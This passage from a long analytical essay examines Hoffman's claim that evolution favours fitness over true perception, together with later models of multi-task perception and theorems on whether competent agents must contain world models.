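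A Truth player concludes that the first food is w₂, with a payoff of 4, and the second is w₃, with a payoff of 3, so it takes the first. The average payoff of that food is (1/13 × 20) + (9/13 × 4) + (3/13 × 3), or 5. A fitness-only player calculates that the average payoff of the second food is (1/5 × 20) + (1/5 × 4) + (3/5 × 3), or 6.6, and takes that one. The Truth player makes the worse choice every time, so it would die out in a population of both kinds of player.

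### How often the two strategies disagree

The theorem concerns how common such cases are. It states that over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the chance that fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of sensory states the animal has. To dominate is to do better no matter which strategy the opponent uses. The bound passes one half when there are more than five sensory states, and approaches 1 as the number grows. With the two sensory states of the example it is −1, which is no guarantee at all.

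The proof first assumes that the two strategies have different favourite territories, x_F for fitness-only and x_T for Truth. By definition, no territory has a higher average payoff than x_F. The players have equal chances of choosing first, so when two fitness-only players meet, each one's average payoff is halfway between those of its first and second choices. A Truth player who meets a fitness-only player gets x_T, which is at best as good as fitness-only's second choice. So fitness-only does better than Truth against a fitness-only opponent. It also does better against a Truth opponent, because it always gets x_F, while a Truth player's average payoff would be halfway between those of its own first and second choices.

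Domination can therefore fail only if both strategies favour the same territory. Prakash and colleagues calculate the probability of this by counting cases. With n sensory states, the favourites can match in n ways, and territories can be paired in n(n − 1)/2 ways. Dividing the first number by the second gives a probability of 2/(n − 1) for a match, so the probability of domination is at least 1 − 2/(n − 1), or (n − 3)/(n − 1).

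This last step is faulty. The n(n − 1)/2 pairs are pairs of different territories, so none of them is a match. That error alone is harmless, because two unrelated choices among n territories would match with a probability of only 1/n, which would make the bound stronger. The serious problem is the manuscript's justification for the count, which is that payoffs and prior probabilities have "no canonical relation" to each other. Even if that is true, the two strategies' choices are related, because both use the same payoffs and the same posterior.

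Suppose an animal has ten sensory states, each of which makes one world state 99 per cent probable, and that payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The other possible states can change a territory's average payoff by at most 0.01, so the two strategies must agree whenever the best of the ten most probable states beats the next best by more than 1/99. This happens with probability (98/99)¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, but the count in the proof implies that they agree at most 22 per cent of the time. Even when they disagree, the Truth player loses no more than 0.01 on average. The count is roughly right only if each sensory state leaves so many possibilities open that even the most probable one is unlikely. An animal like that has very uninformative senses, so it isn't surprising that it would do badly by acting only on its best guess.

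### What the losing strategy throws away

The valid part of the proof is the tautology that no territory has a higher average payoff than the one with the highest. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the basic result circular for a similar reason, since it amounts to the claim that evolution favours whatever improves fitness. Okasha's result about Bayesian updating already covers this, because it applies to every rival policy, including one called "Truth".

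The main objection to the theorem is that the winner uses correct probabilities. In the food example, both players work out that, given x₂, there is a one-in-five chance of the excellent food w₁. The Truth player is overconfident because it then acts as though that chance were zero. The fitness-only player takes the chance into account, so it is the more accurate of the two if accuracy means having correct probabilities and acting on them.

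Sharper senses would help as well. If the two foods are independent of each other, an animal that could see exactly which kinds it had been offered would average about 8.05, compared with 6.6 for the fitness-only player and 5 for the Truth player. So the theorem shows what it costs to throw away uncertainty, and gives no reason to think that accuracy is costly. Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, a study of how bees and bats could locate objects, describes the difference between the strategies in much the same way: one looks for the peak of the probability distribution and the other averages over it. (Worden also argues that the result fails for animals with many complex choices to make.)

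Prakash and colleagues have reasons for defining Truth as a guess at the most probable scene. Many vision scientists treat perception as a search for that scene, the guess has the best chance of being exactly right, and people seem to see one scene at a time, not a blur of all the possibilities. The theorem has some force against the view that perception delivers only a single best guess, because an animal built that way would lose out to one that kept track of the alternatives. But few people who think perception is accurate need to hold that view. Prakash and colleagues themselves note that other ways of scoring errors lead to other estimates, such as the mean of the posterior.

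Their other defence is that they gave the fitness-only strategy a posterior only to compare the two strategies on equal terms. They doubt that real perception involves any inference about states of the objective world. This reply is better than it may seem, because an animal could learn by trial and error that x₁ is worth 5 and x₂ is worth 6.6, and then choose correctly without representing the three foods at all, like Okasha's animal with its rule "if unsafe, climb".

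However, the manuscript also claims that the theorem holds when payoffs change, because at any moment both strategies face the same payoff function. This requires a fitness-only player that can recalculate average payoffs. If the payoff of w₁ fell from 20 to 2, the average for x₁ would become about 3.6 and the average for x₂ would become 3, making the first food the better choice. A player with the posterior could switch as soon as it learned of the change. A player that stored only the two old averages would keep choosing the second food until it learned new ones. To adapt at once, it would need probabilities about the world.

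### Payoffs drawn at random

The second set of theorems, in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, doesn't depend on how an animal makes decisions. Prakash and colleagues ask how many payoff functions preserve the structure of the world. For order, this means that the payoff must never fall as the amount of something rises, or must never rise. Suppose there are n states of the world and m possible payoffs. Each state can have any of the m payoffs, so there are mⁿ payoff functions. They leave out the (m − 1)ⁿ functions that never reach the highest payoff, on the grounds that no strategy could do really well under them. The share of the rest that preserve order is

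2 × C(n + m − 2, m − 1) / (mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten states and ten payoffs, that is about 1 in 67,000, and it approaches zero as the number of states grows.

They prove similar results for three other structures. Permutation groups describe the ways objects can be rearranged, cyclic groups describe repeated steps such as turns of a wheel, and measurable spaces specify which events have probabilities. In each case, the share of payoff functions that preserve the structure goes to zero, except for some trivial measurable spaces. They conclude that we have zero probability of perceiving any of these structures accurately.

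One objection is that nature does not draw payoff functions at random. Prakash and colleagues reply that counting every function equally is the standard unbiased method. They say that anyone who prefers another method must explain why the logic of natural selection requires it, and they do not believe anyone can.

The reply calls for the wrong kind of explanation, because physics and chemistry constrain payoffs before selection starts. Air with 20.9 per cent oxygen is about as good to breathe as air with 21 per cent, because the body's chemistry responds gradually. In a random payoff function, neighbouring amounts have unrelated payoffs, so 20.9 per cent might be ideal and 21 per cent deadly. The count also implies that the standard examples of the interface theory should almost never occur. The payoffs for water, salt and oxygen rise to a single peak and then fall. Even if we include functions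 that only rise or only fall, such functions make up about 1 in 1,400 of the total when there are ten states and ten payoffs, and their share also goes to zero. This method of counting is therefore a poor guide to which payoffs animals actually face.

Someone could also object that many payoff functions nearly preserve order, so perception would too. Prakash and colleagues answer that such functions are equally close to countless structures that do not exist in the world. That is true, but it does not make the approximation less useful. A map of London with a few streets slightly out of place is also close to the maps of countless imaginary cities, but people could still use it to find their way around London.

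The step from payoffs to perceptions is also weaker than it looks. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* illustrates it with a creature that eats a resource called "stuph" and sees only two shades of grey. If more stuph is always better, the creature does well to see light grey where there is a lot. If a medium amount is best, it does better to see light grey for medium amounts and dark grey for both extremes, so the shades no longer follow the order of the amounts. But with a third shade, the creature could see low, medium and high amounts in order and feed at the medium ones, as the critical realist in the 2010 games did with its three colours. A payoff that peaks in the middle therefore favours perception that loses this order only when the animal can make too few distinctions, or when extra ones reduce its fitness.

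### What a perception is about

Jonathan Cohen, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, said in remarks published by the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) that the games show one accurate strategy beating another. The winner accurately represents payoffs, while the loser accurately represents resources, which the game's designers deliberately separated from payoffs. On this reading, the interface player's green means something like "a good amount", so the player is right whenever it sees green.

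Hoffman replied in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019) that one need not know what a perception means to judge whether it is accurate. He said that logicians can tell that an argument is invalid without knowing what its sentences are about. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* adds that an error-correcting code can detect a corrupted message without anyone knowing what the message means.

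Neither comparison settles the matter. Cohen replied in the comments that nobody in the dispute thinks perceptions are formally invalid. An error-correcting code works only because sender and receiver have agreed in advance which messages are legitimate, whereas the dispute about perception is over what should count as a legitimate message. In Cohen's example, the signal "one if by land, two if by sea", how much information the lanterns carry depends on whether all sea routes count as the same. Similarly, a player that sees territories with four and five cans of food as identical has missed something if its perceptions are about cans, but not if they are about payoffs, and the game does not determine which they are about.

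Hoffman also argued that perception cannot accurately represent payoffs, because payoffs would cease to exist if the organism did. Cohen replied that his hand would cease to exist if he did, yet he can see it. He also objected to the requirement that accurate perception preserve all the structure of the world. Some physically different surfaces look the same colour, and the eye cannot detect very small differences in size, but few people conclude that vision fails to represent size. Hoffman answered that his framework assumes only that one can assign probabilities to states of the world, so it applies to coarse and ambiguous perceptions as well.

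Much of this disagreement is about which standard to apply. As Hoffman says, the interface player's yellow fails to preserve order, because it covers both "rather too little" and "rather too much". But Cohen points out that it need not be false. It is closest to an omission, the mildest kind of useful fiction. Whether the omission misleads depends on what the animal has to do next. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* treats the success of interface strategies as a special case that arises when there is only one task.

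### Whether the argument defeats itself

Jeremy Stafford-Deitsch, another commenter on Leiter Reports, asked how Hoffman could rely on evolution to reach a conclusion that undermines the reasons for believing in it. Biologists found the evidence for natural selection by looking at organisms, and if Hoffman is right, organisms are icons. Pendaran Roberts took the objection further, arguing that if selection tunes perception to payoffs, it should do the same to reasoning, and then nobody has grounds to trust a theorem. Hoffman and his co-authors had suggested that selection might favour accurate mathematics. Roberts replied that any test of this would itself use mathematics, so the test would be circular. The psychologist John Hummel, in the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, also found the theory self-contradictory.

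*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* replies that the argument needs only the abstract core of Darwin's theory, often called Universal Darwinism. On this view, better strategies will spread wherever there is variation, selection and retention, whether or not DNA and organisms exist as we perceive them. Bagwell (2023), in *Debunking interface theory*, argues that this reply leads to a fatal dilemma.

The reply has a serious drawback, because the abstract core contains no facts about water, salt or oxygen. Without what people have learned by observation, Hoffman can no longer appeal to the fact that many payoffs peak in the middle, and has to rely on counts of random functions. If he keeps the observations, he is trusting perception about things he calls icons. The abstract core also does not establish that human perception came about by variation, selection and retention, since the evidence for that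 comes from fossils, breeding and genes.

He could instead present the argument as a conditional: if our perceptions are accurate enough to show that we evolved, then we evolved in a way that makes accurate perception unlikely. This argument, which has the same form as Plantinga's argument against naturalism, wouldn't require him to believe its premises. But it would show only that belief in evolution and belief in accurate perception fit badly together. It would leave open which to give up, so it wouldn't establish that space and time are an interface, like a computer desktop. It would still need the step from evolution to inaccurate perception, where the theorems are weakest.

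*Darwin's "Horrid" Doubt Revisited* (Esposito, 2025) examines several evolutionary arguments against truth and finds that each either defeats itself or fails to account for some empirical evidence. Esposito still thinks nobody can reject these arguments for good without assuming a necessary link between fitness and truth, and that modern evolutionary biology makes such a link very hard to establish.

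But a defender of perception may not need a necessary link. The results on foraging and betting provide a conditional one, whose conditions can hold for some of an animal's perceptions but not others. More modest claims about interfaces also avoid the charge that they refute themselves. A biologist who trusts her own eyes can show without contradiction that a frog's eyes don't distinguish flies from BBs.

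## One representation used for many tasks

The players in Hoffman's games had one task, to pick the territory with the highest payoff. Real animals use the same senses for many tasks, and several of Hoffman's critics have argued that this gives animals a reason to perceive more of the world than any single payoff requires.

The psychologist Barton Anderson made this point in 2015, using salt as an example. An animal with an interface strategy for salt would have the same problem as people with the imaginary oxygen sense described earlier. It would know that its salt level was wrong, but not whether to eat salt or drink fresh water. To correct the level, it needs a sensation that keeps rising with the amount of salt, even though the payoff rises and then falls. The peaked payoff gives the animal a reason to prefer middling amounts, but no reason to perceive the extremes as alike. Dalla Riva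 notes that Anderson offered no formal model of this.

Trial and error is a partial solution. If badness came in degrees, the animal could try a little more salt and stop if it felt worse. But this takes time, and an animal with only two sensations, good and bad, would learn nothing until it crossed the boundary between them.

Hoffman and Singh considered in 2012 whether serving several payoff functions would make perception more accurate. They saw "no principled reason" why it should, but left the question open until someone built detailed models. Hoffman was less cautious in *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2016), where he wrote that accurate perceptions are "never more fit" than equally complex ones tuned to fitness. The models built since then mostly contradict him, although the meaning of "accurate" varies between them.

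### A second cue

*Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (Martínez, 2019) starts with a game much like Hoffman's. An animal chooses among three fruits. Each has a ripeness between 0 and 1, and its payoff depends on ripeness along a bell curve that peaks at 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.15. The animal has four possible sensations, which are ranked. It takes the fruit that produces the highest-ranked sensation and breaks ties at random.

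In this game, the best order-preserving strategy earns an average of 0.479 and the best interface strategy earns 0.675, while choosing at random would earn about 0.376. The order-preserving animal does badly because its top sensation has to cover the best fruit and everything riper. It will take a rotten fruit with a ripeness of 1, worth almost nothing, over one with a ripeness of 0.3, worth 0.41. The interface animal reserves its top sensation for fruit close to the most valuable ripeness.

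Most of this gap comes from the rule for choosing. If the order-preserving animal could prefer an intermediate sensation, as the critical realist in the 2010 games did, it would get about 0.65 with the same four sensations.

Martínez then made the payoff depend on two cues. Many bark beetles choose trees by both smell and bark colour. In his model, the payoff peaks at an odour of 0.2 if the bark is dark and at 0.8 if it is light. Dark and light bark are equally common, and the beetle can see which it is facing. An odour of 0.2 gives a payoff of 1 on dark bark and almost nothing on light bark, so the beetle could not judge how good a tree is from smell alone, whatever its sense of smell was like.

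The best strategy now preserves order, so the beetle's sensations rise with the strength of the odour. The beetle prefers the lowest sensation on dark bark and the highest on light bark. This strategy earns 0.66, compared with about 0.4 for an interface strategy that follows the light-bark payoff and 0.44 for one that gives its top sensation to both peaks. Martínez found that this advantage disappears if the two peaks are less than about one standard deviation apart, because the beetle then has nearly the same payoff function on both kinds of bark.

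The comparison is somewhat unfair to the interface beetles because it makes them keep the same ranking of sensations on both kinds of bark. A beetle whose sense of smell follows the light-bark payoff would earn about 0.64 if it could reverse its preferences on dark bark. It lumps together the odours that are worst on light bark, but most of these are good on dark bark. So the model gives a strong reason to keep weak odours apart from strong ones, but only a slight reason to keep all the odours in order.

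### From one payoff function to 2,000

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, used simulated evolution to find out what happens as the number of tasks grows. Their world has 11 resources, ordered from least to most. An agent sees each one as either red or green, so its perceptual strategy is a list of 11 colours. A strategy counts as veridical if all the reds are on one side of all the greens. Only about 1 per cent of the 2,048 possible strategies are veridical. Each simulation begins with 1,000 agents with random strategies.

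The agents make 100 choices per generation. For each choice, the program selects a payoff function and offers between 2 and 11 of the resources. An agent knows the payoff function, works out which colour is worth more on average, and takes a resource of that colour. It can prefer red for one choice and green for the next, but it can't change which resources look red. Agents leave offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each colour in an offspring's strategy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping.

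Berke and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each number of payoff functions, for 1,500 generations each time. They counted the runs in which the most common strategy at the end was veridical:

| Number of payoff functions | Runs that ended veridical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The 8 per cent were largely accidents. They tended to occur when the payoff was higher at one end of the range than the other, so that separating good resources from bad also separated large from small. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82 per cent of all agents in the final generation split the resources almost evenly, into five of one colour and six of the other. Another 11 per cent had a strategy that would have been veridical if one resource at one end had been the other colour.

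Far fewer tasks are enough to favour veridical perception if they differ sharply. In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues varied the overlap between pairs of payoff functions. When the two were almost identical, 90 per cent of the runs ended with an interface strategy. When they overlapped by about half, 91 per cent ended with a veridical one, and when they overlapped by only a tenth, all the runs did. A simple split between low and high works best when the payoffs are high in different parts of the range, as they are when they overlap so little.

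Berke and colleagues' simulations show that when an animal has to group things together and has many uses for them, it does best to group those of similar size. This is a narrower result than their conclusion that people probably "perceive the world as it is, after all". An agent with the winning strategy perceives only two kinds of thing, small and large, so it can't tell the smallest resource from the fifth smallest.

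Having many tasks favours representations that preserve order only if the payoffs for each task already reflect that order to some extent. All the payoff functions in these simulations were smooth, so neighbouring resources had similar payoffs. If payoffs instead varied unpredictably from one resource to the next, Berke and colleagues would expect no strategy to have an advantage, however many tasks there were. They consider smoothness a safe assumption because an animal would have no reason to perceive a quantity that had no regular connection with its payoffs. Whether payoffs were smooth also determined how much the theorems about randomly drawn payoffs could show.

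Berke and colleagues point out that an animal might also escape the pressure if its perception has more dimensions than it has tasks, because each dimension can then specialise in one task. A frog might have one sensation for "good place to lay eggs" and another for "good place to feed". They think that people have far too many goals for this, but that a dung beetle may have only one use for its ball of dung.

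### What tasks separate

Dalla Riva (2026) replaced the simulations with a general theory. In this theory, a code assigns each state of the world to a percept, and the animal uses the same code for every task. A task is a payoff function f. The task distance between two states is the average squared difference between their payoffs:

σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²]

where the average E[ ] is over all the animal's tasks, and gives more weight to tasks that are more frequent or matter more. The tasks separate two states if this distance is greater than zero. A code is ecologically veridical if it never gives the same percept to two states that the tasks separate. (It may also make distinctions that no task needs, since the theory attaches no penalty to them.)

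Berke and colleagues describe an imaginary frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools but finds its food in fresh ones. Suppose there are four kinds of pool, all equally common, and the frog lays eggs and feeds equally often. The payoffs are:

| Pool | Laying eggs | Feeding |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 6 |
| Slightly salty | 6 | 2 |
| Moderately salty | 6 | 2 |
| Very salty | 0 | 0 |

If the frog only laid eggs, it would need just two percepts, "good" for the two middle pools and "bad" for the fresh and very salty ones. But the fresh and very salty pools differ for feeding, so their task distance is (0² + 6²)/2, or 18. The two middle pools have a distance of 0 because they are equally good for each task. An ecologically veridical frog therefore needs three percepts.

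Dalla Riva measures how badly a code performs by its risk, the average squared error the animal makes when it estimates payoffs from its percepts. A frog that sees the fresh and very salty pools as the same has to estimate that each is worth 3 for feeding. It is wrong by 3, so the squared error is 9. This happens in half the pools and on half the occasions, so the risk is 9/4, or 2.25.

In general, each pair of states that a code merges adds

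π(w₁) × π(w₂) × σ²(w₁, w₂) / π(C)

to the risk, where π is the probability of a state and π(C) is the total probability of all the states that share the percept. For the fresh and very salty pools this is (1/4 × 1/4 × 18)/(1/2), which is again 2.25. Since π(C) can't exceed 1, merging two states always creates a risk of at least π(w₁) × π(w₂) × σ²(w₁, w₂). If the tasks separate every pair of states, then any code that merges a pair has a risk of at least the smallest probability squared times the smallest task distance. A code has zero risk only if it is ecologically veridical.

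An animal may not have enough percepts for this. Its best code is then the grouping of states with the lowest total risk. If our frog has only two percepts, its best code is the egg-laying one, with a risk of 2.25. The best order-preserving code, which separates the fresh pool from the other three, has a risk of 3.33. So adding a second task doesn't necessarily change the best code for an animal with few percepts. The best code also depends on how often each task occurs. If feeding makes up more than about 61 per cent of the frog's occasions, the code that divides pools into "fresh" and "not fresh" is better.

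Dalla Riva treats the number of percepts as given. *The evolution of lossy compression* describes how an animal might arrive at that number by balancing what it loses by confusing one state with another against the energy it uses to perceive them.

Adding a task never reduces the number of states that a veridical code must distinguish, because states separated by one task remain separated when others are added. Dalla Riva also proves that in a large population, under certain conditions on mutation, selection leads towards the lowest-risk code that mutations can reach. In an exact calculation with four states, at least 93 per cent of the population ended up with ecologically veridical codes whenever there were enough percepts.

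### How demanding the standard is

Dalla Riva presents the theory as resolving the dispute between Hoffman and Berke, but it changes the meaning of "veridical". Berke and colleagues call a code veridical if it preserves order, even if it gives nearly all states the same percept. Dalla Riva calls a code fully veridical if it gives every state its own percept, in any order. None of Berke's agents could meet this second definition, because they have two colours for 11 resources. A code that assigned 11 colours to the 11 resources in a scrambled order would meet it, but would not be veridical by Berke's definition.

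Unscrambling the colours has no benefit in the theory, because names for percepts are arbitrary and all codes that make the same distinctions have the same risk. Selection favours order only when percepts are scarce and payoffs are smooth, since merging neighbouring states then does the least harm. If each state's payoffs were instead drawn independently at random, every pair of states would have the same task distance. With equally common states, risk would then depend only on how many percepts an animal used, so a code that coloured 11 resources in alternating stripes would do as well as one that divided them into small and large. Dalla Riva's codes have no noise, but noisy senses might provide another reason for order, because an animal that sometimes confused neighbouring percepts would make smaller mistakes if they stood for similar states.

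Ecological veridicality is even compatible with perceiving nothing but payoffs. The frog could have one percept for "no good for eggs, excellent for feeding", one for "excellent for eggs, poor for feeding", and one for "no good for either". This code has zero risk, and a frog could use it without knowing that the pools differ in saltiness. Hoffman could reasonably describe it as an interface with more icons. Anderson's animal also needs percepts that indicate which way to go from where it is, and a theory like this one predicts such percepts only if choosing a direction is among the tasks.

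Risk is also not the same as lost payoff. Suppose the frog only feeds, and can always leave for another pond where feeding is worth 3. It should stay in fresh pools and leave all the others. If it saw the other three kinds of pool as the same, it would make exactly the right choices, but Dalla Riva's formula would still give it a risk of 0.67, because it misjudges how bad each pool is. This is the problem of thresholds that came up with Okasha's animal in the tree. Selection acts on choices, so it will often tolerate more merging than the theorem suggests. (Reinforcement learning has a related idea, value equivalence, which requires a model to be right only about what affects the value of actions.)

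How far apart tasks place two states may also matter more than whether they separate them at all. If payoffs can take any value, exact ties are extremely unlikely, so a single task will usually separate every pair of states. With enough percepts, one payoff function would then make the fully veridical code the only one with zero risk. But many of the distances between states would be tiny, and selection has little effect on tiny advantages.

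Dalla Riva simulated populations of 500 animals, with 11 states and 11 percepts, that evolved for 5,000 generations under six families of tasks. In the family where every pair of states was far apart, about 63 per cent of the animals ended up with fully veridical codes. The next family reached about 17 per cent, and the other four stayed near zero. Mutations kept merging states that were close together, and the animals that merged them lost too little for selection to remove them. The number of tasks per generation made almost no difference within a family.

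The least accurate populations in these simulations also had the lowest risk. Their tasks barely penalised confusing one state with another, whereas each mutant in the most accurate population made serious mistakes. Good performance on a set of tasks is therefore weak evidence of an accurate representation unless the tasks heavily penalise such confusion.

### Senses that change with the goal

Berke and Dalla Riva assume that perception stays the same when the goal changes. If pools looked one way to the frog when it was hungry and another way when it was ready to lay eggs, the frog could use a different interface for each task, and Hoffman's results would apply to each separately. Dalla Riva accepts this, and expects that an animal that can partly adjust its senses to its current task would need fewer distinctions at once and so perceive the world more coarsely.

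Psychologists call perception cognitively impenetrable if what a person knows or wants can't change how things look. Visual illusions are the usual evidence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear to have different lengths, even after the viewer has measured them. There are also hundreds of reports of the opposite, such as a finding that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. That effect vanished when experimenters gave people another explanation for the backpack, which suggests that participants had been guessing the experiment's purpose. Berke and colleagues find such criticisms persuasive, but they acknowledge the controversy and make their argument conditional on perception being impenetrable.

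*Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (Schaffner, Bao and colleagues, 2023) found that human senses adapt to rewards, at least with training. Participants saw two striped patches and judged which was closer to diagonal. In some training sessions, they earned a fixed amount for each correct answer. In others, they earned more the closer the chosen patch was to diagonal. Most of the patches were nearly horizontal or vertical, as most edges are in natural scenes.

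If every mistake loses the same amount, a person with limited precision should concentrate it on the common angles. If the payment depends on the angle, some mistakes lose much more than others, and a person earns more by moving some of that precision to the rare diagonals. Participants trained with angle-based payments made this shift. In a separate task, they became more consistent when reproducing diagonal angles and slightly less consistent with angles near horizontal or vertical. Fixed payments produced no such shift.

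The first experiment had 25 participants. In a second, with 61, the shift appeared only for patches in the parts of the visual field where people had trained. This suggests that the change happened at an early stage of vision, where the brain still handles each location separately, rather than during later decision-making. The statistical evidence is modest, since several key effects had P values of about 0.04.

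Schaffner and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks on the task. The first part of each network compressed the images, and the rest made the choice. They trained a network to be accurate, froze the first part, and retrained the rest for angle-based payments. This network earned less than one trained for those payments from the start. Making the later part larger didn't help, because it couldn't recover information that the first part had discarded. When they unfroze the first part, the difference disappeared.

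These results are evidence that perception can change, but not that the interface switches with every goal. The participants adapted over sessions of training, and someone who sees a branch as firewood and a moment later as a weapon has no time to adapt. All the tasks that come up between adjustments still have to use the same representation.

The participants also did not come to see diagonal and horizontal stripes as alike, which an interface strategy might require. They became more precise about some angles and less precise about others, as Dalla Riva's theory would lead us to expect when one task gains weight and precision is limited. Schaffner and colleagues also consider payoffs that peak in the middle, citing Anderson's worry about salt. In one simple strategy they describe, an animal still represents the physical quantity and then applies a threshold to it, so it would know which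 side of the peak it was on.

### Tasks that have not come up yet

Changing payoffs can have a similar effect to having several tasks at once. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception*, imagine sparrows that eat worms. A mutation that makes worms smaller spreads because the sparrows prefer big ones. A sparrow that perceives only "enough worms" will go on treating the old number as enough, while one that perceives the number and size of the worms separately can see that it needs more.

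They also give a simple model. Two features of the environment, x and y, rise and fall at different speeds, and the payoff is x + y − xy/I, where I is a constant. An interface perceiver always expects the initial payoff. A partly accurate perceiver sees x and y and adds them, ignoring the last term. At first the features have hardly changed, so the interface perceiver is almost exactly correct. Angelucci and colleagues therefore can't be right that the partly accurate perceiver is closer to the true payoff at every moment after the start. For example, if both features start at 1, I is 2, and y changes half as fast as x, the interface perceiver is closer for about the first seventh of x's cycle. In the long run, though, the partly accurate perceiver is closer about 85 per cent of the time.

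In the model, the interface perceiver never learns, so the result mainly shows the danger of relying on an outdated payoff. Angelucci and colleagues describe the model as a sketch. In another of their models, animals differ in how much they know about their surroundings. When the harm from each unforeseen change equals the basic penalty for gathering information, the best share of the relevant facts to know is 1 − 1/√f, where f is the number of harmful changes per generation. With four such changes an animal should know half the facts, and with 100 it should know 90 per cent. This is a reason to know more when the world is less stable, but the model doesn't distinguish knowledge of the world from knowledge of payoffs.

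Ecological veridicality is relative to the tasks an animal's ancestors faced, which Dalla Riva regards as the theory's central insight. By this standard, bats and monkeys can both perceive the same forest accurately while making different distinctions. But the standard does not require distinctions that have not yet mattered. Our frog has zero risk even though it cannot tell slightly salty pools from moderately salty ones. Suppose a predatory crab arrives that can live only in the moderately salty pools. A frog that could taste the difference could learn within its lifetime to avoid them. The ecologically veridical frog could only learn to avoid both kinds, losing every place where its eggs can hatch, or keep using both and risk meeting the crabs.

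## Proofs that competent agents contain a world model

Dalla Riva's frog has to tell pools apart, but it doesn't have to predict what will happen if it jumps. A world model makes such predictions by giving the probability of each possible next state, for any current state of the world and any action. Since 1970, researchers have tried to prove that any agent that controls its surroundings well enough must contain such a model, however it acquired that ability. A successful proof would be strong evidence that selection for achieving goals produces true beliefs, because agents without them could not succeed.

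### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). The theorem concerns a regulator that responds to the state of a system, and an outcome that depends on both. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The system includes the bird and the gun, the regulator is the relevant part of the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They define successful regulation as making the outcome vary as little as possible.

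Suppose that when the bird flies in from the left, the hunter sometimes responds in one way and sometimes in another, with different outcomes. Shifting towards the response whose outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less varied, so this hunter is not the best possible regulator. All the responses that a best regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without doing worse. This means the simplest best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states. They concluded that a successful and efficient brain has to learn by forming models of its environment.

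The proof's sense of "model" is much too weak to support that conclusion, since it would include a regulator that did the same thing in every state. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that the paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen". He points out that the proof lets the regulator see the state of the system directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Conant and Ashby themselves noted that some of the best regulators are not models even in their sense, and set those aside as unnecessarily complex. Their definition of success is also odd, because it would count a heating system that kept a house at exactly minus ten degrees as a perfect regulator.

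Wentworth repaired the theorem in two steps. He first showed that when a regulator has incomplete information, the simplest optimal one behaves as though it computed the posterior and then acted on that alone. The regulator may not actually compute a posterior, just as Okasha's animal may only follow the rule "if unsafe, climb". To get a model that the regulator really stores, Wentworth then added a memory. The agent receives some information and must remember it until more arrives, and the later information determines which of many possible tasks it will face. Memory takes resources, so the agent stores as little as it can. If every pair of different posteriors calls for different acts in at least one task, the best agent's memory must hold exactly the information in the posterior. The tasks then have enough different thresholds for acting that any error in the stored posterior would lead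 to a wrong act in at least one of them.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops nearly all the assumptions. It counts an agent as a good regulator if the agent can keep itself and its environment within some set of acceptable states indefinitely. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, and these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives input. Even a doorstop qualifies, but it has only one internal state, so the observer has to credit it with a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this case as well as agents whose beliefs depend on evidence, such as a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. They say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. Because the theorem covers doorstops, it can't show that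 success requires an accurate picture of the world.

### Agents that adapt to changes

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that does well under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model. Such a model specifies which variables affect which others, and how strongly.

In their setting, the agent observes some facts and makes one decision, such as a forecast or a diagnosis, that doesn't affect the environment. Someone may interfere with any of the environment's variables, either with certainty or with some probability, for example by fixing one at a certain value. The agent knows what the interference is. Its regret is the gap between its expected payoff and the best one possible. For almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, if an agent has zero regret under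 every such interference, its policy determines the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that influence its payoff. If its regret is small but not zero, the policy determines an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret.

The proof uses the points at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose a forecaster earns a pound for each correct prediction of whether there will be a storm, and storms naturally occur on 80 per cent of days. An engineer has a machine that prevents storms, and tells the forecaster that it will run on a randomly chosen share q of days. Predicting a storm is better as long as 0.8 × (1 − q) is greater than 0.5, so a good forecaster switches to predicting no storm when q passes 0.375. Anyone who observed that switch could calculate the natural probability of a storm as 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

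The same method reveals what an agent knows about causes. A good forecaster's switching point moves if the engineer lowers the air pressure, but not if the engineer jams the barometer's needle at "low". An agent that knew only that low readings go with storms could not tell these cases apart. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

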